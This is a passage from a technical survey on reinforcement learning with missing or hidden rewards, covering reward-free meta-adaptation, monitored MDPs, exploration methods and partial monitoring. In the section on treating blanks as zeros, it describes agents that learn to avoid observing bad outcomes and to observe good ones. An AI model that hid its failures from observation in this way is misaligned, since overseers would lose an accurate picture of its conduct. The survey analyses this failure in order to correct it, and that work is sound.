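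*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later version of the survey by Beck and colleagues, illustrates this with a robot chef. The robot's maker fits a few laboratory kitchens with sensors that detect scratched counters, water damage and broken furniture. The learner uses these sensors to train the robot, but they would be too expensive to install in every customer's home, so the robot has to adapt to a customer's kitchen without them.

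This setting assumes that the tasks differ only in their dynamics, the rules by which states follow one another. To see why, let $m$ be the unknown task, and suppose the policy observes the states but not the rewards. After $t$ steps, the probability of each task is

$$P(m \mid h_t) \;\propto\; P(m) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k, m)$$

The starting state is assumed to reveal nothing about the task. If every task has the same dynamics, the product is the same for every $m$, and the policy has no more information about the task at the end than at the start. For example, a running robot whose task is either "forward" or "backward" can't tell which from its own movements. But a wheeled robot can detect a locked wheel from its movements, and the right response follows from a goal it already had in training.

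The tasks could also differ in their rewards if the policy observed something that revealed the difference, such as the lamp on the two-armed machine.

### No-Reward Meta Learning

A recurrent policy can adapt in this way if it receives past observations and actions. *NoRML* (No-Reward Meta Learning; Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) instead updates the policy's parameters. It builds on MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which trains a starting policy so that one gradient step on a few episodes of a new task produces a good policy for that task. The gradient step normally needs rewards to calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action did than the policy usually does from that state.

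Yang and colleagues replace the calculated advantage with a learned function $A_\psi$, which takes the state, the action and the next state:

$$\theta' = \theta + \theta_{\text{offset}} + \alpha \sum_{(s,a,s')} A_\psi(s,a,s')\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner draws several tasks and runs the starting policy on each, recording transitions without rewards.
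2. It applies the update above to get an adapted policy for each task.
3. It runs the adapted policies and records their rewards.
4. It adjusts $\theta$, $\theta_{\text{offset}}$ and $\psi$ to increase those rewards.

After deployment, only the first two steps are needed, and only for the one new task. The offset, which is the same for every task, lets the starting policy explore widely while the adapted policy acts more consistently.

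One test shows how $A_\psi$ can replace the reward. An agent on a plane has to get from (0,0) to (1,0), but each task rotates its movements by an unknown angle. If the rotation is 90 degrees anticlockwise, "right" takes the agent up to (0,1) and "down" takes it to the goal. Because $A_\psi$ receives the next state as well as the action, it can give "down" a high value and "right" a low one. The update then makes "down" more likely. On an unrotated task, the trained function peaked at the action that led straight to the goal.

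$A_\psi$ need not match the true advantage, because the learner trains it only to produce useful updates. This helped when rewards were sparse. In a version of the task where the reward was $-1$ at every step until the agent reached the goal, MAML did much worse than it had with more informative rewards, even though it still received rewards during adaptation. No-Reward Meta Learning learned a function similar to its earlier one.

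The second test was to balance a pole on a cart using an angle sensor with an unknown error of up to 10 degrees either way. No-Reward Meta Learning and MAML both reached the maximum score of 500, and No-Reward Meta Learning did so faster. A single policy trained across all the sensor errors, without any adaptation step, couldn't solve the task.

The third test used a simulated running robot whose two hip motors might be swapped. No-Reward Meta Learning clearly beat MAML and could adapt from a single episode, while MAML needed at least five. But the single policy without an adaptation step earned a return similar to No-Reward Meta Learning's, with a less stable gait. The pole task is therefore better evidence that adaptation was necessary.

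### Learning the dynamics from one episode

The standard version of No-Reward Meta Learning collects 25 episodes before it adapts, which is a lot for a damaged robot. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Ada and Ugur, 2024) replaces 24 of them with simulated episodes, so the robot needs only one real episode.

They first train the policy and $A_\psi$ as Yang and colleagues do, keeping the recorded transitions. They then use these transitions to train a conditional neural process, a network that makes predictions from a small set of examples. One part of the network, $g$, encodes each example transition as a list of numbers. The average of these lists describes the dynamics of the current task. The other part, $f$, uses that average to predict the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the next state after a new action:

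$$(\mu, \sigma) = f\left(s, a, \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(s_i, a_i, s_i')\right)$$

On a new task, the network takes its examples from one real episode and simulates 24 more. $A_\psi$ evaluates the transitions in all 25 episodes, and the policy takes one update step. The network never receives rewards, even in training.

In the table below, both methods get the same amount of real data. In the last column, No-Reward Meta Learning gets 25 real episodes. The scores are average returns after adaptation, so higher is better.

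| Task | Real data | No-Reward Meta Learning | Ada and Ugur | No-Reward Meta Learning, 25 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated movements | 1 episode | −11.49 | −1.02 | −1.20 |
| Pole with sensor error | 5 transitions | 144.6 | 424.1 | not reported |
| Pole with sensor error | 50 transitions | 238.5 | 427.0 | not reported |
| Walker with changed body and friction | 10 transitions | 1566.4 | 1684.6 | 1755.1 |
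| Walker with changed body and friction | 1 episode | 1609.0 | 1844.6 | 1755.1 |

The simulated episodes helped a lot on the first two tasks. On the walker, the differences are small compared with the 95% confidence intervals, which extend more than 300 points either side of each average. This test therefore doesn't show that either method is better. The tasks in each test share one reward function, as the method requires. If the goal changed, $A_\psi$ would still steer the policy towards the old one, even if the network predicted every movement correctly.

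### A frozen reward predictor on a damaged robot

An agent can also adapt by using a world model to predict rewards after the real ones stop. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) trained Dreamer agents on simulated robots for 20 million steps with rewards. They then damaged the robots by locking one wheel of a rover, disabling three of a spacecraft's 12 thrusters and bending a robot arm's screwdriver by 15 degrees.

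Each agent had 60 minutes of interaction to adapt. The learner froze the observation encoder and the reward predictor and updated only the part of the world model that predicts how states change. It then trained the policy inside the updated world model, using the predicted rewards.

Without adaptation, the policies failed on all three tasks. With adaptation, they recovered quickly at first but never did as well as agents that kept receiving the true rewards. The adapted policies' performance then became unstable and declined, especially on the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks.

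Orsula and colleagues suggest that the model's internal states drifted away from those the reward predictor was trained on. This is plausible because the predictor takes the recurrent memory as one of its inputs, and the updates change how the network computes that memory. The same physical situation can then produce a different predicted reward, even though the predictor is unchanged.

Stopping early would avoid some of the decline, but without rewards the robot can't measure when its performance has peaked. A designer could choose a stopping time from simulated failures, although real damage might require a different one. Orsula and colleagues propose limiting how far the updates can change the model. Their evidence comes from three runs per task, all in simulation, and the adaptation needs far more computing power than current space hardware can provide.

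### Training first and getting the reward later

The opposite problem arises when the reward is available only after training. A company that makes robot chefs may not know what each customer will want. It can let the robot practise in a kitchen, but the reward function comes from the customer.

*Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) handles this by generating its own training tasks. One method, described in the tutorial, trains a set of different behaviours, each with a label $z$. A classifier $q$ tries to guess the label from the state, and the behaviour earns

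$$r(s,z) = \ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that label. A behaviour earns more by reaching states that distinguish it from the others. The classifier then supplies reward functions for meta-reinforcement learning. This approach assumes that the dynamics stay the same after training and only the reward function is new. The policy therefore needs rewards after deployment, because its movements can't reveal the goal.

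Behaviour foundation models do something similar with a policy that can pursue many reward functions. They describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and assume that the reward is roughly a weighted sum of them, $r(s) \approx \phi(s)^\top z$. During training, they learn $\psi(s,a,z)$, the expected discounted sum of future features when the policy acts according to $z$. The value of an action is then

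$$Q(s,a,z) = \psi(s,a,z)^\top z$$

In the corridor, $\phi$ could have one entry per cell, 1 for the robot's current cell and 0 for the others. The weights in $z$ are then the rewards for the five cells, and $\psi$ gives the expected discounted number of visits to each cell. The robot can learn to reach every cell without receiving any reward. If it later receives 0 in cell 5 and 1 in cell 1, fitting $z$ to these rewards makes the policy go to cell 1, with no further training.

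These models originally needed a large set of states labelled with rewards to estimate $z$. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) estimates $z$ during deployment from the rewards the agent receives, so the agent can choose where to go to learn more about its task.

### Combining both kinds of adaptation

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that behaviour foundation models failed when they had to learn across environments with different dynamics. Their solution, MetaBFM, estimates the dynamics from observations and actions, and the goal from rewards. On a humanoid robot facing different winds and gravity, the dynamics estimate alone reduced the error in copying recorded movements from 132.7 to 121.5. A model trained and tested without these changes had an error of 117.2.

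The agent needs both sources of information in their version of Wind, a task from the comparison by Ni and colleagues. Here the agent moves on a plane without observing the wind $w$ or the goal $g$:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + w, \qquad r_t = e^{-\lVert s_t - g \rVert} + \mathbf 1[s_t \text{ is in a small disk around } g]$$

The agent can infer the wind from a single move, but it can't locate the goal without rewards, however many moves it makes. Outside the disk, the distance to the goal is $-\ln r_t$, so a reward of 0.61 means the goal is about 0.5 away. An agent that knows this formula can locate the goal from the rewards at three positions that aren't in a straight line.

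MetaBFM combines reward-free learning with ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on whatever reward functions the designer has. After training, two settings determine whether the policy explores, follows rewards as it learned to do in training, or fits $z$ to a new reward function.

In Wind, the training goals left out one quarter of the possible directions. On new tasks with goals in the directions covered by training, MetaBFM nearly matched standard meta-reinforcement learning. With goals in the missing quarter, it did much better when it fitted $z$ to the rewards. But it took more than 20 episodes to reach its best performance, because it didn't have the distance formula and had to learn how rewards related to its features.

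The same trade-off appeared when Grigsby and colleagues trained a simulated walker on 10,000 bodies, rewarding it only for walking forward. Standard meta-reinforcement learning failed when the new reward was for walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch. MetaBFM did better on all three by fitting $z$, but on the original forward-walking task, fitting $z$ worked noticeably worse than following rewards as in training.

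In MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, MetaBFM performed about as well as standard meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 training tasks but failed on all five new ones. It did learn to reach new hidden targets near places its gripper had visited while exploring. These results, from a single training run, suggest that a reward supplied later can help the agent select and direct behaviour it has practised, but may not be enough to teach it a new skill. The designer also has to choose MetaBFM's settings for each new task, and Grigsby and colleagues leave open how to do that in deployment.

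## Learning when the reward is shown only some of the time

A learner may also see its reward only some of the time during training. For example, the owner of a household robot may score its chores but be out for most of the day, and sensors may cover only some of the rooms. If the robot spills water while nobody is watching, the spill is just as bad, but the robot receives no score for it. The score may not arrive later either, because the floor can dry before the owner comes back.

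### Monitored MDPs

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give a formal model of this situation. A monitored MDP consists of an environment and a monitor. The environment is an ordinary MDP with states $s^e$, actions $a^e$ and rewards $r^e$. The monitor is a separate process that determines which of those rewards the learner receives. It has its own states $s^m$, such as whether the owner is home, and its own actions $a^m$, such as asking for a score. It also has its own reward $r^m$, which is often a cost of monitoring. At each step the learner receives $r^m$ and a displayed reward

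$$\hat r^{\,e}_{t+1} \sim M(r^e_{t+1}, s^m_t, a^m_t)$$

which is either a number or a blank, written $\bot$. The objective counts the environment's actual rewards, displayed or not:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(r^e_{t+1} + r^m_{t+1}\right)\right]$$

The agent's actions can change what the monitor displays, sometimes many steps later. The monitor cannot change $r^e$, so hiding a spill from the owner does not reduce the penalty for it.

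A missing reward differs from a displayed zero because the action could have earned any amount. Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with three locations, A, B and C, where the agent can ask to see its reward without a penalty. A round trip between A and B earns −10 one way and +2 the other, while a round trip between B and C earns −1 and +1. The agent should go back and forth between B and C, for a total of 0 per trip instead of −8. But an agent that treats missing rewards as zeros can choose to see the reward only on the move that earns +2. The trip between A and B then appears to earn 2, so the agent keeps making it.

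The policy in a monitored MDP observes the full state of both the environment and the monitor, so, as in any other MDP, it doesn't need the reward as an input. Missing rewards are a problem for the learning algorithm, because its update formula uses the reward.

### A corridor with a monitoring button

The optimal policy can differ from the behaviour needed to learn it. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show this in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts in the second cell from the left, and the episode ends when it collects a coin. The agent sees the coin's reward only if it has pushed a button, which carries a penalty.

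Suppose the corridor has five cells, the coins are worth 1 and 10, and one push costs 1 and turns monitoring on for the rest of the episode. Without discounting, the four plans earn:

| Plan | Total reward | What the learner receives for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Go left, no button | 1 | blank |
| Go right, no button | 10 | blank |
| Push the button, go left | 0 | 1 |
| Push the button, go right | 9 | 10 |

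The best policy is to go right without pressing the button. A learner that never monitors can't discover this, because it sees a blank for both coins. Two monitored episodes, one for each coin, are enough to find the best policy, and the penalties for pressing the button total 2. Further monitoring would add penalties without teaching the learner anything new.

This works because the coins keep their values from one episode to the next. On the two-armed machine with no lamp, however, a new coin flip picks the arm that gives reward in every episode. If the machine charged a fee $c$ to display the first reward, a policy that paid the fee would earn $9.5 - c$ instead of 5. If $c$ is below 4.5, the policy should pay in every episode, even after training, and it needs the displayed reward as an input.

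### What to do with a blank

When a reward is not shown, the simplest options are to record it as zero, skip the update, or estimate it with a reward model. Parisi and colleagues compared these options using Q-learning on a grid of nine cells, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In the first version, the agent can choose to see the reward on any step, but loses 0.2 each time it does. The second version adds penalty cells that give −10. The third keeps the penalty cells and adds a button in one corner that turns monitoring on or off, and the agent loses 0.2 on each step with monitoring on. The best policy takes a safe route to the goal without choosing to monitor, and turns monitoring off on the way if it was on at the start.

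The table describes the policies after 10,000 steps. All 100 runs of each method gave the same result.

| Treatment of a blank | Simple grid | With penalties | With a button | What the learned policy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record a zero | fails | fails | fails | Pays to see the goal reward and walks over penalty cells unmonitored |
| Skip the update | fails | fails | fails | Pays on every step, and moves at random when the button has left monitoring off |
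| Learn separate values for the two rewards and maximise their sum | optimal | optimal | fails | Walks into a wall in the starting cell if monitoring is on |
| Learn separate values and put the environment's first | optimal | optimal | fails | Never switches monitoring off |
| Fill the blank from a reward model | optimal | optimal | optimal | Takes the safe route and avoids monitoring costs |

Recording an unobserved reward as zero makes the agent overvalue penalty cells and undervalue the goal when it isn't monitoring. With monitoring, the agent receives −10.2 for stepping onto a penalty cell and 0.8 for reaching the goal. Without monitoring, it records zero for both, although the goal's true reward is 1. The agent therefore learns to avoid monitoring bad outcomes and to monitor good ones despite the 0.2 deduction.

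Skipping the update when the reward is hidden keeps false rewards out of the value estimates, but it leaves the estimates for unmonitored moves at their starting values. In these runs, the policy learned to depend on monitoring. With higher starting values, it could just as well have favored unmonitored moves without any evidence about their rewards.

Skipping also discards the monitor reward, which the learner always receives. Keeping separate values for the two rewards avoids this, but the learner then has to combine them. In the starting cell of the third grid, with monitoring on, the safe route down has the highest environment value, while the short route over the penalty cells has the highest monitor value because it ends the negative monitor rewards sooner. Each value is calculated as if the agent will next take the best action for that reward alone, so the sum is highest for bumping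 into the wall, which postpones the choice between the routes. If the environment values take priority, the agent won't detour to the button, because switching off the monitor earns no environment reward.

The reward model $\hat R(s^e, a^e)$ is a table of the average displayed reward for each environment state and action. The learner runs ordinary Q-learning on the combined states and actions of environment and monitor, with $\hat R(s^e_t,a^e_t) + r^m_{t+1}$ in place of the reward. Because $\hat R$ does not depend on the monitor's state or action, once the learner has received −10 for a penalty cell with monitoring on, it also uses −10 for later visits with monitoring off.

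Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy in any finite monitored MDP that meets three conditions, given enough exploration and suitable step sizes:

- The agent can get from any combined state to any other.
- For every state and action of the environment, there is some situation in which the monitor displays the reward.
- A displayed reward is always the true one.

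The last condition matters, for example, if the monitor clips rewards to between −1 and 1, as is common in reinforcement learning. The round trip between A and B then appears to earn 0, the same as the trip between B and C.

Convergence can still be slow. When the rewards were noisy, a learner that received every reward reached the optimal policy up to twice as fast as the learner with a reward model, which needs several displayed rewards to average out the noise. All these grids are also tiny, so ordinary random exploration was enough to find the rewards.

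### Paying for each reward, and why optimism fails

Work on active reinforcement learning had already studied a simpler case, in which the agent can pay a fixed cost $c$ to see any reward. If $q_t$ is 1 when the agent pays and 0 when it doesn't, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_{t+1} - c\,q_t\right)\right]$$

This is a monitored MDP with one monitor state, two monitor actions (ask or don't ask) and a monitor reward of $-c$ for asking. Monitored MDPs also allow requests that fail, penalties that vary, and rewards that become visible only after a sequence of actions.

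Parisi and colleagues credit Schulze and Evans (2018) and Krueger and colleagues (2020) with pointing out that optimism, a standard exploration method, fails when rewards cost money to see. An optimistic agent starts with high estimates for anything it hasn't tried and acts on them. If an estimate is too high, the agent lowers it after seeing the reward and tries something else.

In the corridor with the button, the correction never arrives. Suppose the learner starts by guessing that each coin is worth 20, knows that a push costs 1, and uses a discount factor of 0.9. The left coin is one move away and the right coin is three moves away, so the plans look like this:

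| Plan | Apparent value |
|---|---|
| Go left, no button | 20 |
| Push the button, go left | 19 |
| Go right, no button | $0.9^2 \times 20 = 16.2$ |
| Push the button, go right | 15.2 |

The agent goes left without pushing the button and sees a blank instead of its reward. The estimate stays at 20, so the agent makes the same choice in every later episode and earns 1 each time. Whatever the coins are worth, a plan that includes the button looks worse than the same plan without it. Another common way to explore is to draw a plausible version of the task at random and act as well as possible in it. This doesn't help either, because once the agent treats that version as known, the best plan never gives up reward for information.

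More frequent rewards elsewhere wouldn't help either. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin. An optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

### Exploring without reference to reward

Parisi and colleagues' remedy, directed exploration, separates the choice of where to explore from any estimate of reward. The learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state, where states and actions include the monitor's. At every step $t$ it does the following:

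1. It finds the state–action pair $g$ with the lowest count $N_t(g)$, breaking ties in a fixed order so that it doesn't switch targets on the way.
2. It calculates $\beta_t = \log t / N_t(g)$.
3. If $\beta_t$ is above a fixed threshold, it takes a step towards $g$. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value.

With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, the learner seeks out any pair it has tried fewer than 7 times by step 1,000, or fewer than 14 times by step 1,000,000. It therefore keeps trying every pair indefinitely, including "push the button", but spends a shrinking share of its time exploring.

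To choose its steps, the learner keeps a second set of values, which estimate the discounted number of future visits to each target $g$. It learns them by Q-learning, with a made-up reward of 1 whenever the agent reaches $g$ and 0 otherwise. The learner can always compute this reward itself, so it can learn these values even when the real reward is hidden. Behaviour foundation models also learn expected visits this way, before they have a reward function.

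Suppose the agent can reach any target within $D$ steps on average, and call the threshold $\tau$. Parisi and colleagues prove that the expected share of time spent exploring is below

$$|\mathcal S||\mathcal A| \times D \times \frac{1 + (\log t)/\tau}{t}$$

where $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ is the number of state–action pairs. This goes to zero as $t$ grows, so the behaviour converges to the optimal policy under the same three conditions as before.

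Parisi and colleagues tested the method on small grids and corridors with a large coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. Some contained toxic clouds, quicksand or a current that pushes the agent back. They combined each environment with five monitors:

- One blanks out each non-zero reward half the time, at random.
- One displays the reward if the agent pays 0.2.
- One has a button that switches monitoring on and off.
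- One has four experts, of whom only one is available at any step.
- One requires the agent to complete a costly sequence of actions first.

The baselines were optimism, random exploration and three methods that add bonuses for rarely tried actions. All of them used a reward model to estimate the rewards the agent didn't observe. Across 100 runs per setting, only directed exploration found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. Optimism worked best when the environment was deterministic and every reward was visible.

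Optimism failed even with the random monitor, which imposes no penalty, so the penalty for observing the reward can't be the whole explanation. The reward models started with random guesses between −0.1 and 0.1. Replacing a missing reward with such a guess probably lowered the high estimate for a coin before the learner had received that coin's reward.

The method uses a lot of memory because it keeps a separate table for every target. A grid of 36 cells with five movements and an option to ask for the reward has 360 state–action pairs, so the tables need 129,600 entries. The agent also spreads its visits evenly across all pairs, including those that could never lead to a new displayed reward.

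### Rewards that no monitor will ever display

If a sensor never covers some parts of a home, the convergence results no longer hold, because the learner can't tell apart two tasks that differ only in the rewards it never receives. Parisi and colleagues call such a task unsolvable if no single policy is best in all possible versions.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) use a minimax objective for these cases. They assume that any reward the monitor can never display has the lowest possible value, $r_{\min}$, and look for the best policy under that assumption. If the monitor can display every reward, this is the same as looking for an ordinary optimal policy.

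This kind of caution can make the agent pass up a larger reward. Suppose the button in the corridor can reveal the left coin's reward but never the right coin's, and rewards can be as low as −10. The minimax policy takes the left coin and earns 1, though the right coin would have earned 10. The designer also has to supply $r_{\min}$, because the learner has no data to estimate it from.

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, extends an older method that learns a model of the task and plans with it. The older method adds a bonus to each estimated reward, which shrinks as the learner collects data. If a reward were permanently hidden, its bonus would never shrink, and the learner would keep trying to observe it forever. Monitored MBIE-EB therefore alternates between two kinds of episode.

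In an *optimise* episode, the agent plans with estimated rewards that are optimistic only where the learner has some evidence. With $N^e$ for the number of times the monitor has displayed the reward for an environment state and action, the estimate is

$$\tilde R^e = \begin{cases} \bar R^e + \beta^e / \sqrt{N^e} & \text{if } N^e > 0 \\ r_{\min} & \text{if } N^e = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\bar R^e$ is the average displayed reward and $\beta^e$ is a constant. Further bonuses cover uncertainty about the monitor's reward and about how states change.

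Used alone, this rule would stop the agent from ever finding a reward that is merely hard to see. In an *observe* episode, the agent ignores the task's rewards and plans to obtain displayed rewards it has never had before. After $n$ attempts that all produced blanks, the learner uses an upper bound on the chance that the next attempt will succeed:

$$1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

With $\beta = 3$, the bound is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually stops trying to observe rewards that seem permanently hidden. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

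Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first bound on learning time for monitored MDPs. With high probability, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum on all but about

$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance that the monitor displays a reward. Reducing that chance from 100% to 5% makes the bound twenty times larger. They show in a simpler bandit setting that no method can do much better than this dependence on $\rho$. The proof applies to a version that finishes all its observe episodes at the start, which isn't the version they ran.

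Their main test is a grid called Bottleneck, with a treasure worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake that gives −10, and several cells that also give −10 but never display it. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid the cells with the hidden penalty and reach the treasure, even when the monitor displayed rewards only 5% of the time it was on. Directed exploration kept entering those cells because its reward model never changed its initial guess for them, which was close to zero. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that directed exploration would also converge if its reward model started with pessimistic guesses, so the starting values account for much of the difference on this grid.

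The broader comparison is better evidence for planning with a learned model. Monitored MBIE-EB did better in 43 of 48 combinations of environment and monitor from the earlier study and about equally well in the other five. All the rewards in those tasks are observable, so pessimism about hidden ones can't explain the gain. Kazemipour and colleagues tuned the exploration settings by hand for each environment, which may explain some of it. When they gave the learner a correct model of the 5% monitor in Bottleneck, it needed 30% fewer steps on average. This is useful to a designer who knows when the owner is home or which rooms have sensors.

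### Generalising to places without a monitor

The methods so far store their estimates in tables with a separate entry for every state, so seeing a reward in the kitchen teaches the agent nothing about the hall. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replace the tables with neural networks. One network learns to predict displayed rewards from the environment's state and action. A second uses these predictions to learn Q-values for the combined states and actions.

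In their test, a robot waters eight plants on a grid of 100 cells. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering the floor. Even if we treat the plants as interchangeable, there are about $10^{17}$ states, far too many to store in a table.

When the robot could take a penalty of 0.2 to see a reward, the version with the reward model soon stopped doing so and came close to the best possible return. The version that recorded blanks as zeros took the penalty on every step, and the version that skipped blanks took it only when it watered something. Neural networks therefore don't remove the problems that the simpler treatments caused on the nine-cell grid.

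In the next experiment, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. This task is formally unsolvable, because no displayed reward rules out that watering is bad on the right. The robot still watered plants properly in both halves and earned about the same reward in each. The reward model had learned what a dry plant looks like, and plants looked the same on the right. A strict minimax policy would have treated every action on the right as if it earned the worst possible reward.

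Then Mohammedalamen and Bowling put four cacti in the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus gives a reward of −1, but the robot never observes it. The robot watered the cacti about as often as it watered plants, although the two were encoded differently. The reward model had over-generalised from plants to cacti, which it had no data on.

They measure over-generalisation by dividing the model's average squared error where rewards are blank by its average squared error where they are displayed. The ratio was 1.004 in the room with only plants and more than two billion in the room with cacti. Predicting +1 when the truth is −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the second ratio is large mainly because the error in the monitored half was almost zero. Comparing the two errors directly is more useful. In practice a designer can't make either comparison, because computing the error on blank rewards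 requires the true rewards. Testing the model on new episodes from the monitored half wouldn't reveal the problem, since those episodes contain no cacti.

### A cautious policy for unfamiliar objects

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions are similar where the data constrain them and tend to differ elsewhere. At each update, the learner samples $N$ of the models and changes the policy to raise its average score under the $k$ models that score it lowest. A 1-of-10 policy ($k = 1$, $N = 10$) is more cautious than a 5-of-10 policy, and a 10-of-10 policy isn't cautious because it uses the average of all the sampled models.

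They tested this in a room whose monitored half contained plants and cacti. The other half also held new kinds of plant. The robot's input encoded each object with three binary channels: $(1,1,0)$ for a plant, $(0,1,1)$ for a cactus and $(0,0,0)$ for the floor.

A linear model shows how a learner can form strong opinions about objects it has never met. Many linear models fit the known rewards for watering a dry plant, a cactus and the floor exactly. The one with the smallest weights is

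$$\hat R = -0.2 + 1.07x_1 + 0.13x_2 - 0.93x_3$$

The table compares its predictions with the average number of times per episode that a policy trained on a single neural reward model watered. The last two columns show how the cautious policies changed that number.

| Object | Encoding | Linear prediction | Waterings with one reward model | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, monitored half | 1,1,0 | 1.00 | 3.28 | ×1.30 | ×1.29 |
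| Plants, unmonitored half | 1,1,0 | 1.00 | 4.13 | ×1.17 | ×1.16 |
| New | 1,0,0 | 0.87 | 4.01 | ×0.20 | ×0.19 |
| New | 1,1,1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | ×0.56 | ×0.41 |
| New | 0,1,0 | −0.07 | 0.01 | ×0.27 | ×0.25 |
| New | 1,0,1 | −0.07 | 0.00 | no change | no change |
| New | 0,0,1 | −1.13 | 0.00 | no change | no change |

The neural network shows much the same pattern, even though it isn't linear. The robot often watered the object encoded as $(1,0,0)$, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a "super-plant" because its encoding is the exact opposite of a cactus's. The average of 4.01 over 30 runs is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

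The cautious policies watered this object about a fifth as often and still looked after the ordinary plants. Caution may not be the only cause, because the cautious policies use many reward models while the ordinary policy uses one, and averaging over several models can remove errors even without caution. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use this to explain why the cautious policies watered ordinary plants more often. The 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 results are also nearly the same for the super-plant. A 10-of-10 policy would separate the effects of caution and averaging, but their comparison doesn't include one.

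A designer can also use the ensemble to decide where to add monitoring. If the reward models predict different rewards for watering an object, showing the reward once could correct all of them. Asking the owner to score that one action may be better than having the robot avoid the object permanently.

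## Learning when the reward is never shown

If no monitor ever displays the reward, the reward is latent. It still counts towards the objective, but the learner receives only other signals. Whether the learner can find a good policy depends on what it knows about those signals.

### Two machines that look the same

Suppose a two-armed machine pays into an account that the learner can't see. A light turns green after every pull of the left arm and red after every pull of the right arm. There are two versions of the machine:

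| | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | green light, reward 1 | red light, reward 0 |
| Machine B | green light, reward 0 | red light, reward 1 |

Any sequence of pulls produces the same colours on both machines, so the learner can't tell which one it has. A policy that pulls left with probability $p$ earns $10p$ on machine A over ten pulls and $10(1-p)$ on machine B. The totals add up to 10, so every policy earns 5 or less on at least one machine, and more training doesn't change this.

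On each machine, the light determines the reward exactly. A designer who logged the rewards and measured the mutual information would find that the observations contain all the information about the reward. But the learner also has to know which colour means a reward, and it can't work that out from the colours alone.

Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, make the point general. Take any task with rewards of 0 and 1, swap the two rewards everywhere, and swap the meanings of the signals to match. The new task has the opposite rewards and the same observations. (As printed, their example leaves the meanings unswapped, but the argument needs both swaps.)

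To learn anything, the learner needs knowledge that rules out one of the two machines. The designer can tell it what every signal means, or give it a weaker assumption about how signals relate to rewards.

### Partial monitoring: a known table of signals

In each round of partial monitoring, the learner picks an action $i$ while the environment picks a hidden outcome $j$. One table gives the loss $L(i,j)$, which is the negative of the reward, and another gives the signal $H(i,j)$. The learner knows both tables but sees only the signal. Its regret over $T$ rounds is its expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single action.

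The learner doesn't need to know the losses themselves, because it only has to compare actions. A game is globally observable if, for any two actions $i$ and $k$ that could each be best, there are functions $w_a$ such that

$$L(i,j) - L(k,j) = \sum_a w_a\big(H(a,j)\big) \quad \text{for every outcome } j$$

A learner that tries all the actions can then estimate which of the two is better by adding up weighted signals. (The span condition for predictive state representations has the same form, but there the rewards themselves had to be weighted sums.)

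Local observability is stricter. Each action is best for some range of outcome probabilities, and two actions are neighbours if their ranges share a border. A game is locally observable if the learner can compare any two neighbours using only the signals from those two actions and from any others that are equally good all along the border, so the comparison never requires taking a clearly worse action.

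Bartók, Foster and colleagues showed in a 2014 classification that these conditions determine how fast regret must grow in any game with finitely many actions and outcomes. The rates below are the best a learner can guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, and the last column ignores constants.

| Type of game | Regret | Regret at $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| One action is always best | 0 | 0 |
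| Locally observable | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| Globally but not locally observable | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Not globally observable | $T$ | 1,000,000 |

A small game illustrates the last three types. Suppose the two-armed machine has no light, and the arm that would pay can change from round to round. Instead of pulling an arm, the learner can take a loss of $c > 0$ to open a panel that shows which arm would have paid.

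| Action | Loss if the left arm would pay | Loss if the right arm would pay | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull left | 0 | 1 | none |
| Pull right | 1 | 0 | none |
| Look | $c$ | $c$ | shows which arm would pay |

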